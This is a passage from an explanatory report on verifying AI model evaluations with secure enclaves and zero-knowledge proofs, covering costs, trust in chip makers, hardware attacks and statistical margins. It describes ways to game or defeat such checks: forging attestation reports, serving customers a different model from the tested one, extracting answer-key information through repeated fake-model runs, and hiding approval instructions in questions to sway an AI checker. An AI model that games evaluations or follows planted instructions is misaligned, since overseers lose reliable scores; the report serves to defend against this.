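A test that needs the live internet conflicts with the enclave's basic design, which blocks or tightly limits outside communication. Even without hostile code, a model that types part of a secret question into a search engine reveals that part to the search company. The evaluator could load a fixed copy of the relevant web pages into the enclave, but the test would then no longer measure how well the model copes with the real internet. Schnabl and colleagues avoided these problems by choosing benchmarks that a model can answer in text alone.

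### The cost of people's time

Trask and colleagues call legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, but they do not report how many hours either took. A rough calculation shows why they could be right. Suppose that a lawyer or engineer costs $100 an hour, an invented and fairly modest rate. The $8.70 for the 150,000-token test in Amazon's enclave would pay for about five minutes of one person's time. The 28-minute call in the 2024 trial would have cost $47 per participant, although nobody on it had real secrets to protect. If a real test took one lawyer and one engineer on each side a full week, their time would cost

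4 × 40 hours × $100 = $16,000.

Most of this work comes before the model is given the first test question. The lawyers have to settle who pays for the machine, who receives the answers and what the evaluator may publish. The engineers have to prepare the model and the test for the enclave, read the other side's code, and compile the enclave's software to find out which hash to expect. A second test between the same parties should take much less work, because they can reuse the contract and most of the code. But whenever the developer changes the software that runs its model, the evaluator has to review the changes.

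Schnabl and colleagues suggest that enclaves could shift the cost of testing from regulators, who often have small budgets, to developers. This seems plausible for the rent and the work on the model, but a regulator would still need staff who can review the developer's code, or would have to pay someone else to do it.

Before the pilot, experts were more worried about the computing. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that confidential evaluations needed "significant efficiency improvements" before they would be viable for frontier models, citing the 2024 trial with its small language model. Brundage and three of those colleagues also helped write the pilot's technical report, which says that computing is no longer the main bottleneck. The two statements are compatible because the pilot used a small commercial model on one GPU. The B200 measurements, which came out after January,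 address much of the earlier concern for models that fit on one machine, but the concern remains for models that need several.

Brundage and colleagues also want independent teams to try to forge signed reports and get around the monitoring. These tests would add to the cost of preparing a system, but many evaluators could share the results. Alternatively, a developer could show its most sensitive information to a few vetted auditors on its own premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. This requires no special hardware, but the vetting takes a lot of work, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that such methods can be scaled up in every respect.

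Some of the engineering could be done once for everybody. According to *Cove*, a framework presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, researchers have so far built a new protocol for every kind of audit, each time working out afresh how the parties can trust the enclave and one another's files. Cove offers building blocks, each an enclave computation with a signed report, that users can combine into audits with several stages and parties. For example, users can run a secret benchmark on a secret model, or two parties can verify the capabilities of each other's models. The code is public, and the paper reports a complete run of the secret-benchmark audit on Intel TDX.

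If many organisations used the same components, an evaluator could rely on earlier reviews of them and read only the new parts. This would save the most time in tests of open-weight models with standard software. A company like Google would still have to make its own model code acceptable to the evaluator, and the two sides would still need a contract.

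## Whom must the parties still trust?

Someone who checks a zero-knowledge proof has to trust the mathematics and the proof software, but not the computer that made the proof. A test in an enclave also depends on the chip's maker, everyone with physical access to the machine, and sometimes a company that checks the attestation for the evaluator. Engineers can review the code that goes into the enclave, but they can't look inside the chip. Defenders of enclaves reply that several of these parties would have to conspire, which is a good argument when they are separate companies but a poor one when the developer runs the test in its own data centre.

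### What each method takes for granted

Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues compare the two methods in *Confidential Computing Proofs* (2024) and are fairly favourable to enclaves. They work at Microsoft, which rents out enclaves.

| What could fail | Zero-knowledge proof | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Often newer and more specialised | Standard signatures and encryption |
| Preparation | Public parameters, in some systems | The maker's certificates for its chips |
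| Software | The constraints and the toolkit that writes them | The test program, the operating system and closed firmware |
| Hardware | Any computer will do | The chip's design, manufacture and supply chain |
| Location | Does not affect the score | Anyone with access to the machine could matter |

The constraints are probably the weakest point of a proof in practice. For example, in the proof that 9 is the largest number in a list, a programmer might forget the constraint that some entry equals the claimed number. A dishonest prover could then claim that 12 was the largest number, and every verifier would accept the proof. Experts can find such a mistake by reading the code, whereas nobody outside AMD or Intel can read all of their firmware.

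Hardware faults also affect enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs differently. Russinovich and colleagues explain that if a cosmic ray flips a bit unnoticed during the run, an enclave may sign a wrong result, but a prover will produce a proof that fails the check.

Russinovich and colleagues write that a proof typically contains no information about the secret data, so even a future computer powerful enough to forge proofs could not extract a model's weights from an old proof. In an enclave, by contrast, the hardware has to protect the questions and the weights as well as the score.

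### The collusion argument

Trask and colleagues argue that when a test runs in an enclave, the cloud operator could read the questions or fake the run only with help from the chip's maker. The operator has the machine but lacks the secret numbers inside the chip, and the maker is not involved in running the machine. An evaluator that thinks the two are unlikely to conspire can be confident that its questions are safe.

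Trusting the chip maker is often reasonable, because a maker that helped one customer spy on another would put its whole server business at risk. Cloud operators also have reason to look for flaws in the chips they buy. In February 2025, for example, AMD disclosed a serious flaw that researchers at Google had reported, and released updates to address it.

But the maker as a company would not have to take part in a forgery. Gloria Z (2026), who wrote *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* as a fellow of the technical governance programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the power to certify chips' keys is as dangerous as a stolen key, because either is in principle enough to forge a report. A thief, or a government with influence over the maker, might therefore be able to forge one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* likewise finds nothing in the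 design that would stop a spy agency and a manufacturer from issuing valid reports for a fake enclave. They would not necessarily be able to decrypt what is already in a genuine enclave, but an evaluator would risk exposing its questions if it sent them to the fake one.

The argument becomes much weaker if one company has several roles. In the 2026 pilot, Google was the developer, operated the cloud, and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation. The table shows who would have to cheat for a developer to obtain the questions, assuming the evaluator has approved all the code in the enclave.

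| Arrangement | If only the chip maker can defeat the chip | If the operator can defeat it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Another company runs the machine, and the evaluator checks the attestation | Developer, operator and chip maker | Developer and operator |
| The developer runs the machine, and the evaluator checks the attestation | Developer and chip maker | Developer |
| The developer runs the machine and checks the attestation for the evaluator | Developer | Developer |

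In the last arrangement, the developer could approve a machine that was not an enclave. An honest chip maker would not prevent this, because the evaluator itself would never check the chip's signature.

### Attacks that the makers exclude

The table's last column matters in practice because researchers have repeatedly broken the guarantees of enclaves from both AMD and Intel, in several cases with physical access to the machine. An operator that can do the same doesn't need the chip maker's help, so the collusion argument fails.

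Intel and AMD both say that they do not defend against such physical attacks. Intel considers them outside the scope of its memory encryption and did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so an evaluator who relied on that catalogue would not learn of them. Intel kept this position after *TEE.fail* (2025) extended the research to its newer server processors. AMD's security notice of October 2025 announces no fix because AMD also considers these attacks out of scope. RAND's guide to confidential computing repeats a vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", but an evaluator should go by what Intel and AMD say instead.

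Parties who use a confidential GPU must still trust the CPU it works with. SecurityWeek reports that Nvidia's system relies on the CPU's enclave as its anchor of trust, and that the researchers' attack on the CPU also broke the GPU's attestation.

Some attacks need only control of the machine's software. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to researchers who claim that a malicious cloud operator can infer secrets from a running enclave. Intel says that the software inside the enclave can prevent this if its programmers follow the company's guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* describes the same techniques as known and out of scope, and also refers programmers to good practice. Preventing these attacks is therefore the responsibility of whoever wrote the program that runs the model. The evaluator would have to check that this program follows the guidance, which it can't do if the developer hides the code.

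Assessments of enclaves differ partly because they consider different attackers. Gloria Z considers an international treaty in which a state might cheat on machines in its own data centres. She finds today's enclaves unacceptably vulnerable under those conditions, but calls the security issues "numerous and fixable". She worries most about the dependence on a few companies to create and certify the chips' keys. Russinovich and colleagues consider ordinary commercial uses and argue that people already trust complex processors for most purposes. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, takes a middle position in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), finding that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications but still adds a significant layer of defence.

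The risk of cheating in a double-blind test is somewhere between the risk under a treaty and the risk under an ordinary cloud contract. A developer in its own data centre has the same physical access as Gloria Z's cheating state, but it usually has much less to gain from stealing a few hundred questions, and a good reputation to lose. However, if a company must pass the test to release a model worth billions, its incentive to cheat could be considerable.

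### Updates, revocation and neutral sites

#### Minimum versions and revocation

An evaluator that rejects outdated firmware has to keep its minimum version up to date. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes a flaw that an administrator could exploit and lists the lowest version a verifier should accept for each type of processor. AMD released the fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025 but didn't publish the notice until April 2026. An evaluator that raised its minimum only after reading the notice would have accepted flawed machines for about four months after a fix existed.

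Checking the version number may not be enough. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), AMD offers a fix for an attack that requires physical access, although it considers such attacks out of scope. A separate bit in the attestation report shows this fix, and the evaluator's software has to check that bit too.

If a chip's key leaks, the maker can revoke its certificate, and verifiers with up-to-date revocation lists will then reject new reports from that chip. Old reports are harder to judge, because a thief with the key could sign a new score and give it an old date. With a dated public log, like the one Schnabl and colleagues propose, readers could still accept a score logged before the key leaked, if they knew when it leaked. But revocation cannot make leaked test questions secret again.

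#### A site that neither side controls

The makers exclude physical attacks, so the evaluator needs to know who has physical access to the machine. Intel gives the same advice and suggests that owners show which machines they control by identifying the chips' certificates. Russinovich and colleagues recommend accepting only chips on a list from a trusted data centre.

An ordinary attestation report does not give the machine's location. Google has a public registry where a verifier can look up an identifier from Intel's certificate. According to Flashbots, a company that develops blockchain software, this lookup distinguishes a Google data centre from "potentially someone's basement". Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes a more general method that combines the chip maker's signature with a second one rooted in the data centre's own hardware.

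This method, which *Proof of Cloud* sets out in detail, assumes that the data centre's owner does not tamper with its machines. Google's registry has the same limit, so it would help an evaluator who trusts Google to guard the building, but not one who wants to hide questions from Google. To hide them, the two sides would need a machine in a third company's data centre, perhaps with cameras and a locked cage that neither side can open alone.

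Some organisations have formed an alliance to check one another's sites. According to zkVerify (2025), a member, they inspect one another's machines through audits and visits and post the evidence in a public registry. This could make false claims about a site harder to sustain, though the members have a commercial interest in approving one another.

#### Independent checks

The evaluator has to trust the software that verifies the chip's signature, so it should use its own or software from someone who has no stake in the result. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, stress that a guarantee is only as strong as the code in the enclave and the program that checks it. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) explains that a verifier who does not want to trust the cloud operator must be able to check every link in the chain. This requires documented formats and preferably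 open-source components.

Trusted code is easier to review when it is short. Xie and colleagues reduced the critical part of their system, which forwards messages to language models, to 851 lines. They planted ten security errors and asked two AI coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten. The software that serves a large model is far longer, so an evaluator should not expect the same success there.

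Publishing the code lets more people look for mistakes, but *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) warns that openness does not ensure security, since open-source software has had serious flaws. Gloria Z would extend openness to the chips, pointing to projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for security hardware, though manufacturing remains opaque. Even if an auditor could inspect a chip factory, everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

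### Why repeating a test can endanger it

A reader who distrusts Intel might be convinced if the same test gave the same score on AMD's hardware. Schnabl and colleagues note that the parties could run their protocol on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can choose which signature to believe. But every system receives the questions and the weights, and a single compromised system can leak them.

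Suppose that each maker's hardware has a 5% chance of failing, an invented figure, and that the failures are independent. For simplicity, a failure lets an attacker both forge the score and read the secrets. With three makers, the attacker can forge all three scores only if all three systems fail:

0.05³ = 0.000125, or one chance in 8,000.

The secrets leak if at least one system fails:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143, or about one chance in seven.

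With one maker, both risks would be 5%. Repeating the test on all three systems therefore makes a forgery 400 times less likely but a leak almost three times as likely. These figures assume that the systems fail independently, which is not fully true, because some attacks work on both AMD and Intel. If all three systems always failed together, both risks would stay at 5%.

The evaluator could limit the danger by repeating only questions it intends to retire. If the scores on these questions agreed across the systems, the full score would be more credible, and a leak would do little harm. But the developer's weights would still be on every machine. Small differences in the scores would not prove fraud, since chips can round numbers differently and a model's answers can vary by chance.

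The parties could also generate a zero-knowledge proof inside one enclave, a combination that Russinovich and colleagues mention. An attacker who broke the enclave might leak the questions and weights, but could not use it to prove a false score. This adds credibility without sending the secrets to more machines, but the proof requires extra computation.

### Leaked tests, leaked models and forged scores

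A leaked test is usually the least serious of the three failures. The evaluator has to write new questions, which may be expensive, but scores from models finalized before the leak remain valid. If nobody notices the leak, later models may get inflated scores for years. Prompts about weapons are a special case because their contents may be dangerous in themselves and nobody can withdraw them.

A leak of the model is worse and practically irreversible, because whoever has the weights can copy them and run the model without the developer's safeguards. For a small commercial model, the loss is mainly financial and shrinks as better models appear. If the model can help people carry out cyberattacks, the public may suffer more than the developer.

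A forged score is the easiest failure to correct, if somebody suspects it. If both sides have kept the files they committed to, they can repeat the test on other hardware and withdraw the false result. But they cannot undo decisions people made in the meantime. If a regulator approves a dangerous model because of a forged score and the developer publishes the weights, withdrawing the approval will not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

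The developer has good reason to insist on running the test in its own data centre, where it can best guard the model's weights. That is the least safe place for the evaluator to send its questions. A neutral site would protect the questions better, but the developer would have to put the weights, its most valuable secret, in someone else's building.

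## What does a verified score say about the model people use?

Even if the test ran correctly and nobody broke the hardware or forged a proof, the score applies only to one set of weights, in one setup, on one set of questions. A customer wants to know how well the service they are using today will answer their own questions, and a verified score is only partial evidence of that.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

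South and colleagues describe a "Volkswagen scenario", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner in official tests than on the road. In it, a vendor gives its model extra safety training, which somewhat reduces its performance, and publishes the safety results, but then serves customers the version without that training.

A provider can also keep the weights and change other parts of the setup. It can save money by running the model at lower precision, with fewer bits per number. It can rewrite the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model reads before each user's message. It can add or remove a filter, a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers. Many of these changes are harmless, but a model that passed a safety test with a filter may be unsafe without it.

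The table shows which changes a customer could detect. The last column refers to the commitment Song proposes and excludes changes small enough to fall within that commitment's tolerance.

| What the provider changes | Hash of the weights | Attested serving | Proof of a past answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, if something ties the hash to the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Precision | Only if the stored weights change | Yes, if the approved program sets it | Yes |
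| System prompt | No | Only if the program hashes it | Yes |
| Filter | No | Only if it runs in the enclave | No |

A hash from an API provider doesn't prove which model is running, because the provider could send the tested model's hash and run another model. In attested serving, the model runs in an enclave and customers check the hardware's signed report, as in the third protocol of *Attestable Audits*. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes secure hardware as the most robust defence against a switched model, but customers also need open-source serving software and a way to check the model's hash. According to *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), only certain Nvidia GPUs support attested serving. A company that serves its models on other chips, such as Google's TPUs, would have to redesign its systems at great cost.

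Trask and colleagues do not describe such a link between the 2026 pilot and Google's public service. If that service uses a different system prompt or filters, customers may get different answers from the ones AVERI graded.

A customer can also challenge the provider to prove that the committed model could have given a past answer. This is weak evidence that it did if the model picks its words partly at random, because several models could have produced the same sentence. In Song's design, the provider therefore commits to its sampling rule and to a secret key that fixes the random choices, as well as to the weights, number formats and hidden prompts. The first version does not cover filters that use separate models, though the provider could commit to each separately.

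Song's measurements suggest that the method would detect a general cut in precision. When all matrix multiplications ran at lower precision, 68% of the computation fell outside the permitted rounding error by one measure and 100% by a stricter one, both above the default limit of 50%. But one prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so a provider could not prove every answer.

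Guo and colleagues rely on spot checks instead. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for proofs of randomly chosen answers. Honest runs differ slightly from one GPU to the next, so the auditor does not demand an exact match. It checks how far the scores that the model gave to possible next tokens were from those of the committed model at full precision. In their example, the provider cheats on a tenth of all requests, and an audit has only a 1% chance of recognising a false answer. Each audit then catches the provider with a probability of 0.001, and 3,000 audits catch it with a probability of

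1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

For a large service, the cost is negligible. However, Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cheats to save or earn money, and they exclude a provider that spends extra computation to serve a different model. A developer that passed a safety test with a cautious model and wants to sell a less cautious one might be willing to spend the extra computation.

If the provider does not cooperate, customers can only compare answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a statistical test that needs one API call per prompt, and reports trials of it on models that were run at lower precision, trained further or replaced entirely. However, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* finds that software tests struggle to detect subtle changes such as lower precision, and that a determined provider can evade them. The probabilities a model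 assigns to its tokens reveal much more, but the auditor needs a genuine copy of the model to compare them with.

Customers of a closed model have no such copy. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) therefore uses only the summaries of a model's reasoning that hosted services provide. A double-blind test could supply another kind of reference. If the developer agreed, the evaluator could record the tested model's answers to some throwaway prompts in the enclave, then later send the same prompts to the public service and compare the answers.

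### Does the score hold for new questions?

A provider can pass all these checks and still mislead its customers. South and colleagues warn that a developer could train its model to suit the test and then serve customers that same model. Luck and colleagues show that a model can earn a certificate of over 99% accuracy on a test its maker knew beforehand, yet get less than 30% right on fresh questions from the same source. Their main experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, and their results for neural networks are preliminary. But the same limitation applies to any kind of model, because the certificate covers only the questions in the test.

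They therefore propose a stronger definition of security. It keeps three familiar requirements: a good model passes, the developer cannot change the model after committing to it, and the proof reveals nothing else about the model. It also requires a model to fail with high probability, however dishonest its developer is, if the model misses the standard by more than a small margin on the whole range of questions from which the evaluator drew the test.

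The margin is necessary because an evaluator can ask only a limited number of questions. Suppose the standard is an error rate of 10% and the margin is two percentage points, so the evaluator passes any model that gets at most 12% of the test wrong. If the test has 10,000 questions, a model with a true error rate of 10% or less will almost certainly pass, and any model that passes almost certainly has a true error rate of 14% or less. A margin of one point would need 40,000 questions to be as reliable.

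This works only if the questions are independent of the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Their commit-sample-prove protocol achieves this independence through the order of its steps. It accepts any standard commitment scheme and proof system, so evaluators could repair some older schemes by reordering their steps.

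A secret test run in an enclave can meet the same condition without revealing the questions to the developer. This works only if the evaluator kept the questions secret before the test and did not copy them from material that developers train on.

Even so, the guarantee covers only questions from the same source as the test. A model that solves 90% of school chemistry problems may do much worse on a working chemist's questions. For safety tests the gap may be wider, because attackers keep trying prompts until one works rather than choosing them at random.

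### The margin of error

Many secret tests have far fewer than 10,000 questions. Suppose that a model gets 450 out of 500 right, or 90%, and that the evaluator drew the questions at random from a much larger pool. The standard error is then

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 2.6 points, so the model's accuracy on the whole pool is probably between 87.4% and 92.6%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The formula that Luck and colleagues use gives a margin of 6.1 points for the same test, because it has to hold for a model of any accuracy.

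If a second model scores 92% on 500 other questions, the margin for the difference is 3.5 points, so its lead may be due to chance. The comparison is more precise if both models answer the same questions. If their results differ on only 20 of them, with the second model right on 15 and the first on 5, the margin falls to about 1.7 points and the lead is probably real. But a reader needs the results for each question to work this out, and a proof or enclave that releases only the total hides them, so the program in the enclave would have to make the comparison itself.

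Safety tests often look for rare failures, so a perfect score can be less reassuring than it seems. A model that gives a harmful answer to 0.6% of prompts has about a 5% chance of getting through 500 prompts without giving one. At that rate, a service that received a million similar prompts would give about 6,000 harmful answers.

These margins account only for the chance involved in drawing questions from a larger pool. If experts wrote all 500 questions by hand, there is no larger pool, and the formula is little help in estimating how the model would do on other questions in the field. If the test contains many variations on the same few problems, the true uncertainty is larger than the calculated margin.

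### What repeated scores reveal

A published score reveals a little about the answer key even if the developer never sees a question. With 500 yes-or-no questions, each run reveals at most log₂ 501 ≈ 9 bits of the 500-bit key, so a developer would need at least 56 runs to learn all of it. But the developer can benefit from the scores without learning the whole key.

Suppose a developer submits a fake model that answers yes or no according to a hash of the question's text. It will get about 250 of the 500 questions right, with an average deviation of about nine. If the score is above 250, the developer keeps the rule, and if it is below, the developer reverses every answer. Either way, the resulting rule is right on about 51.8% of these questions on average.

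After 101 runs with different rules, the developer builds a model that gives the majority answer from those runs to each question. This model would get about 64% right, although it has no relevant ability and the developer has never read the test. The restrictions on hidden code in an enclave would not prevent this, because the method needs only the scores, which are all that leaves the enclave. On a longer test of 10,000 questions, the same method would score only about 53%.

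Repeated runs can also inflate an honest developer's score. Meta tried out 27 versions on Chatbot Arena. If a developer ran that many on the 500-question test, and each had a true accuracy of 90%, the best would score about 92.7% by luck. The effect would be smaller if the versions tended to fail on the same questions.

The evaluator can limit the number of runs, since it has to supply its questions for each one. It should count abandoned runs too and publish the total so that readers can allow for lucky scores. It can also release less information per run. If it rounded scores to the nearest five percentage points, about three-quarters of the fake models would show exactly 50%, and the developer would learn little from them. It could also publish a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by more than the margin of error.

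Fresh questions remove the problem, because a rule fitted to the old answer key does no better than guessing on new questions. But writing 500 new questions would cost $50,000 at an assumed $100 each. A cheaper method is to draw 500 questions at random from a secret pool of 5,000 for each run. With this method, the majority trick would yield only about 51.4% after 101 runs.

An evaluator that never reveals its questions can reuse them more often than one that sends them to the developer after the commitment, but it still has to limit the number of scores.

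### Judging a test that outsiders cannot read

Secrecy also hides bad questions and wrong answers in the key. Anyone who finds a mistake in a public benchmark can report it, but in a double-blind test, a developer whose model loses a point unfairly cannot see the question to dispute it. If 25 of the 500 answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. This 5-point error is almost twice the 2.6-point margin, and adding more questions of the same quality does not reduce it.

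The easiest remedy is to publish a few questions, as MLCommons does with its practice prompts for AILuminate, so that readers can judge the style and difficulty. But the evaluator will be tempted to pick its best questions, and developers can train on similar ones. A random sample is better evidence. In an example from Rajore and colleagues, an auditor reads 100 random questions and finds no fault. This shows that at least 95% of the test is very probably good, but a test of 500 questions could still contain 25 bad ones. To show with the same confidence that 99% are good, the auditor would have to read almost 290.

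The evaluator could also publish the whole test after retiring it. If the evaluator had committed to the questions in advance, outsiders could check every one. This is the most thorough check, but it comes too late for anyone who has already relied on the score, and it is unsuitable for prompts about weapons.

Reviewers can read the test under a confidentiality agreement before the evaluator uses it. A chemist, for example, can tell whether a question is ambiguous, whether the answer key is right, and whether the test covers the subject named in its title. Rajore and colleagues would also want to know where the questions came from and who wrote the answers. But each additional reviewer could leak the test, and few people can check very difficult questions. The public also has to trust that the reviewers are competent and independent.

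The program in the enclave could make the reviewers' work easier by listing the questions on which several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, because the key may well be wrong. It could send this list to the evaluator, who already knows the test questions, and the reviewers could check those first.

Nobody has to read the test to verify a proof that it has a stated property, such as the absence of duplicates. Rajore and colleagues point out that such checks can cover anything a program can calculate from the questions, the answers and a model. An outsider might learn, for example, that a well-known open-weight model scores 40% on the test. An enclave makes these checks simple, because it can use the same questions for the audit and the test.

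Readers can use the 40% as a point of comparison, but they can't tell from it whether the test is difficult or badly written, because wrong answers in the answer key also lower scores. A program can confirm a historical date in the key only if somebody supplies a list of dates that readers trust. Rajore and colleagues acknowledge that their audits may miss faults.

Because a language model can judge what a question means, the developer and the evaluator could agree on an open-weight model, run it in the enclave, and let it report only how many questions seem faulty. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that could serve as a basis for this. The models in that system answered questions about private documents, found common features in private lists, and searched private databases.

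Duddu and He found that an enclave alone was not enough to protect secrets, because a model can repeat them in its answers. They trained the model to resist this and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. The protection lowered performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points. They did not try the system on benchmarks, and they excluded side-channel attacks. Leaks through the answers would matter much less if the checker could report only a single number.

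The checker's judgement is a bigger problem. A model that cannot solve a difficult problem can hardly confirm the answer. A dishonest evaluator could also hide instructions to approve the questions within the questions themselves. If the checker is an open-weight model, the evaluator can test these instructions on its own copy until they work.

An honest evaluator could use the checker to select questions for human review. Suppose, with invented figures, that it recognises 80% of faulty questions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. In a test with 25 faulty questions out of 500, it would flag about 44, of which 20 would be faulty. A reviewer would read those 44 questions instead of all 500. The five faulty questions that the checker missed would stay in the test and could shift a model's score by up to one percentage point.
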